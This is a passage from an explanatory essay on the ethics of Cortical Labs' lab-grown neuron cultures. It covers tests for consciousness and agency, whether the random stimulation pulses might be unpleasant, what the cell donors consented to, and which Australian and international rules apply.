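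Three of the five views make it seem unlikely that today's cultures have experiences, and the other two leave some room for doubt. This suggests that one would need fairly specific assumptions to conclude that the cultures have experiences, and even more specific ones to conclude that they suffer. But counting views doesn't settle the question, and nobody can turn the count into a probability.

### Why a brain test would not settle it

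To look for consciousness in patients who cannot respond, doctors can stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, record the electrical activity it triggers across the brain, and calculate how far a computer can compress the recording. More complex activity compresses less. The resulting score, the perturbational complexity index, tends to be high in people who are awake and low in people under anaesthesia.

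A laboratory could do something similar with a culture by pulsing one electrode and compressing the responses from the others, but the score would be hard to interpret. Doctors know what a high score means in adults because many of those adults can say whether they were conscious. Even infants score differently from adults, and no culture has ever reported anything. *Playing Brains* concludes that a score for the Pong cultures would be impossible to interpret. Noise is another problem, because a system that responded to every pulse with random firing would also produce a recording that is hard to compress.

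### A proposed test for agency

Kagan has also worked on a more modest question, which is how to tell whether a system could be an agent at all. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems by how they turn input into output:

| Class | How it treats input | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|
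| I | Passes it on, perhaps larger or smaller, with no memory | Simple thermostat |
| II | Transforms it by a fixed rule that takes past input into account | Memristor, a component whose resistance depends on earlier current |
| III | Transforms it by a rule that its own past activity changes | Memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity |

They write the simplest Class III system as two equations:

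R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t

T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R_t)

I is the input at time t, R is the response, and ε is random noise. T is the rule that turns input into response, and G then changes T based on that response. In a culture, T would be how the network reacts to pulses, and G would be plasticity.

The classes look different on a graph of output against input. As the input repeatedly rises and falls, a system without memory stays on a straight line, while one with memory traces a loop because it responds differently on the way up than on the way down. If the system also adapts, the loop slowly shifts. Kagan and colleagues showed this with three simulated devices but did not test living cells.

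They propose that Class III is necessary but not sufficient for agency. A culture would almost certainly qualify, and Zhou and colleagues already describe systems like theirs as "third-order". But a simulated electronic component and some artificial neural networks also qualify. The DQN, the program the culture competed against, probably does too while it is learning, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

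Applying it to cells may also be harder than it looks. A culture's responses drift as the cells age, so the loop on the graph could shift even if past responses had no influence on the rule. To establish Class III, a laboratory would have to show that the culture's own activity caused the shift. For example, it could block firing in half of its cultures for a day and see whether the rule changed less in those.

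The proposal does not settle whether the cells have experiences. Kagan and colleagues say that even a high level of agency is not the same as moral status, which they think requires conscious agency. A culture that failed the test might still feel something, unless feeling requires this kind of agency. People with severe amnesia, for example, form few lasting memories but still feel pain. At most, the classes could give researchers a clearer way to describe what a culture does, without words like "sentient".

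### Could the random pulses be unpleasant?

Cortical Labs gives cultures random pulses after a bad result. Zhou and colleagues call these pulses "plasticity inducing" instead of punishment, a term that describes their purpose but doesn't settle whether they hurt.

*Playing Brains* bases its concern on the company's own theory. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist who has worked with Friston, proposes that a conscious creature feels rising uncertainty as unpleasant and falling uncertainty as pleasant. If cultures learn because they avoid unpredictable input, random pulses might feel bad to them. The paper then goes through the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's four conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious, and it must have a model of itself, so that the experience is its own. It must also be in a bad state because something has thwarted its preferences, and be unable to treat that state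 as merely a representation.

*Playing Brains* finds no clear evidence that the Pong cultures suffered, but argues that the free energy principle does not rule it out. A weather program would also meet that standard, since its wrong forecasts count as surprise under the principle. Solms and Friston accept that many predictive processes are unconscious. Whether the cultures could suffer therefore depends on whether they meet Metzinger's requirement that the system be conscious, and there is no evidence that they do. Ordinary plasticity is the simpler explanation of their learning, and it doesn't require anything to feel bad.

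Avoidance alone would not be good evidence of pain. In animals, researchers look for more flexible behaviour. A hermit crab will tolerate a stronger electric shock before leaving a shell it prefers, which suggests that it weighs the shock against another need. A cell culture has nothing comparable to weigh. Testing painkillers would not help much either, because a drug that changed how the cells responded might only be acting on their synapses, as it would in a slice of tissue that felt nothing.

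Anatomy and comparisons between kinds of feedback would provide more useful evidence. If a laboratory added the cell types that detect injury and connected them to tissue resembling the thalamus and cortex, stimulating those cells would be much more worrying. For today's cultures, researchers could run the test of the free energy account that the Pong study lacked, which would compare random pulses after an error with a fixed pattern. If the cells learned as well from the fixed pattern, Cortical Labs could stop using random pulses without impairing learning. This wouldn't show whether the pulses were ever unpleasant, but the question would matter less if they were no longer used.

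### What do the donors agree to?

The neurons in CL1s come from stem cells that volunteers donated, according to the University of Melbourne's *Brett Kagan features in The Age on the future of human computing*. It is unclear exactly what those volunteers agreed to, or whether the dog's cells came from the same donors as those in the navigation study.

A consent form for stem cell research usually explains how staff will take the blood or skin, that the resulting cells may keep dividing for many years, and that other laboratories may receive them. It often also covers genetic testing and commercial use. Ishida and colleagues distinguish broad consent, which allows many kinds of research within a general framework, from specific consent, which names the purpose. Under dynamic consent, donors stay in touch and can update their choices as new uses come up.

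Broad consent with a clause about commercial products might legally cover a biological computer. But a donor who expected their cells to be used in Alzheimer's research may not have imagined them steering a robot dog. The range of uses is already wide. At a museum event in Melbourne in February 2026, living neurons on a CL1 made music through a Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s. Kagan told Widdicombe and colleagues that he wants students, artists and developers to be able to work with living cultures remotely. Some donors would be delighted by such uses and others would object, so it seems better to ask them.

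Ishida and colleagues warn that neural tissue combined with machinery could have military uses. Nothing suggests that Cortical Labs plans any, but some people who would donate cells to help a robot find a target on a map would refuse to donate them for a weapon. A consent form could list military uses separately in one added paragraph.

Withdrawing consent is difficult once a laboratory has turned a donor's sample into a stem cell line and sent copies elsewhere, because the laboratory may be unable to retrieve them all. Ethicists have not agreed whether a donor should be able to recall neurons already grown from the line or only stop more from being grown. Consent forms should therefore state the point after which donors can no longer withdraw.

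Donors do not usually share in profits, and some of the forms they sign rule it out. Courts have given them little help. California's highest court ruled in *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990) that a patient did not own the cells that doctors had turned into a valuable cell line without telling him, although he could sue over the lack of disclosure. Ishida and colleagues see signs that claims of "unjust enrichment", meaning that someone has profited unfairly at another's expense, could change this.

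The cells also raise a more ordinary concern about privacy, because every neuron contains its donor's genome, which may reveal a risk of disease. A customer who rents a CL1 over the internet receives the neurons' electrical signals but not their DNA, so the privacy risk comes mainly from whoever holds the cells.

### Which rules apply?

Cortical Labs and its partners reported that their Pong study followed two Australian documents and had approval from their institutions. The National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research covers people who take part in research, including those who donate tissue. A code on the use of animals in science covers the mice whose embryos supplied neurons. Both documents protect the source of the cells, but neither treats a human culture as something that might have interests of its own. *Playing Brains* criticises the study's ethics statement for saying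 surprisingly little about the issues such a system raises, though the team discussed them in a separate commentary.

The National Statement is also mainly a condition of public funding and of work at universities, not a law that binds every business. A company will normally follow it to collaborate with a university or to publish in a journal that asks for ethics approval, but a demonstration for reporters requires neither a university partner nor a journal. There is no public record of an ethics review of the robot dog, though one may have taken place.

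The best-known international guidelines come from the International Society for Stem Cell Research. They are professional standards without legal force, and they exempt most work with organoids in a dish from specialised ethics review because there is no evidence that such tissue feels pain or is conscious. The society's 2025 revision dealt mainly with models of embryos. Many countries have long forbidden growing a human embryo for more than 14 days, but there is no equivalent limit for neural cultures. *When to create embryos or organoids for research* (2025) argues that the 14-day rule needs rethinking and calls for better ways to assess morally relevant capacities.

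The 2026 consensus paper is the most relevant recent attempt at guidance. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in November 2024, and Kagan's part in it means that a company with a commercial interest helped to write it, alongside many independent ethicists. Ishida and colleagues see no need for a ban. If an organoid became a plausible candidate for sentience, they suggest a review like the one for experiments on animals. Reviewers would ask four questions:

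- Is the aim important?
- Does the method help to achieve it?
- Is there a better option?
- Does the work go further than the aim requires?

Organoids with no plausible signs of sentience would not need this extra review, and by the same reasoning neither would today's thin cultures. If cultures ever did show such signs, robot control would be one of the harder uses to defend, because a few lines of code can steer a robot to a target on a simple map. A study of epilepsy, by contrast, might need human neurons and could reduce the number of mice used in experiments.

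The recommendations don't fully cover the dog. They are about organoids, although Ishida and colleagues want regulators to compare organoids with other human neural cells for consistency. The group says it did not look closely at tissue connected to computers because it wanted to establish the basic principles first. That order is reasonable, but it leaves out the kind of product Cortical Labs sells.

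Neural tissue that learns does not fit well into any existing legal category, such as human subjects, animals, human tissue or ordinary research materials. It is also unclear who would be liable if a machine partly controlled by living cells caused harm. Regulations differ between countries, so a company could place its cultures wherever the rules are loosest.

*Playing Brains* calls for stricter controls until researchers agree on what consciousness is and how to measure it. These would limit the number and type of neurons, what experimenters do with them, and how long the experiments last. Fixed limits would be hard to justify now because nobody knows which number of neurons matters. Disclosure would be easier. For each public demonstration, Cortical Labs could publish the number and types of cells, their age, the stimulation they received, the terms of the donors' consent and the name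 of the committee that reviewed the work. None of this would require a theory of consciousness, and most of it would also help outsiders judge what the cells had done.
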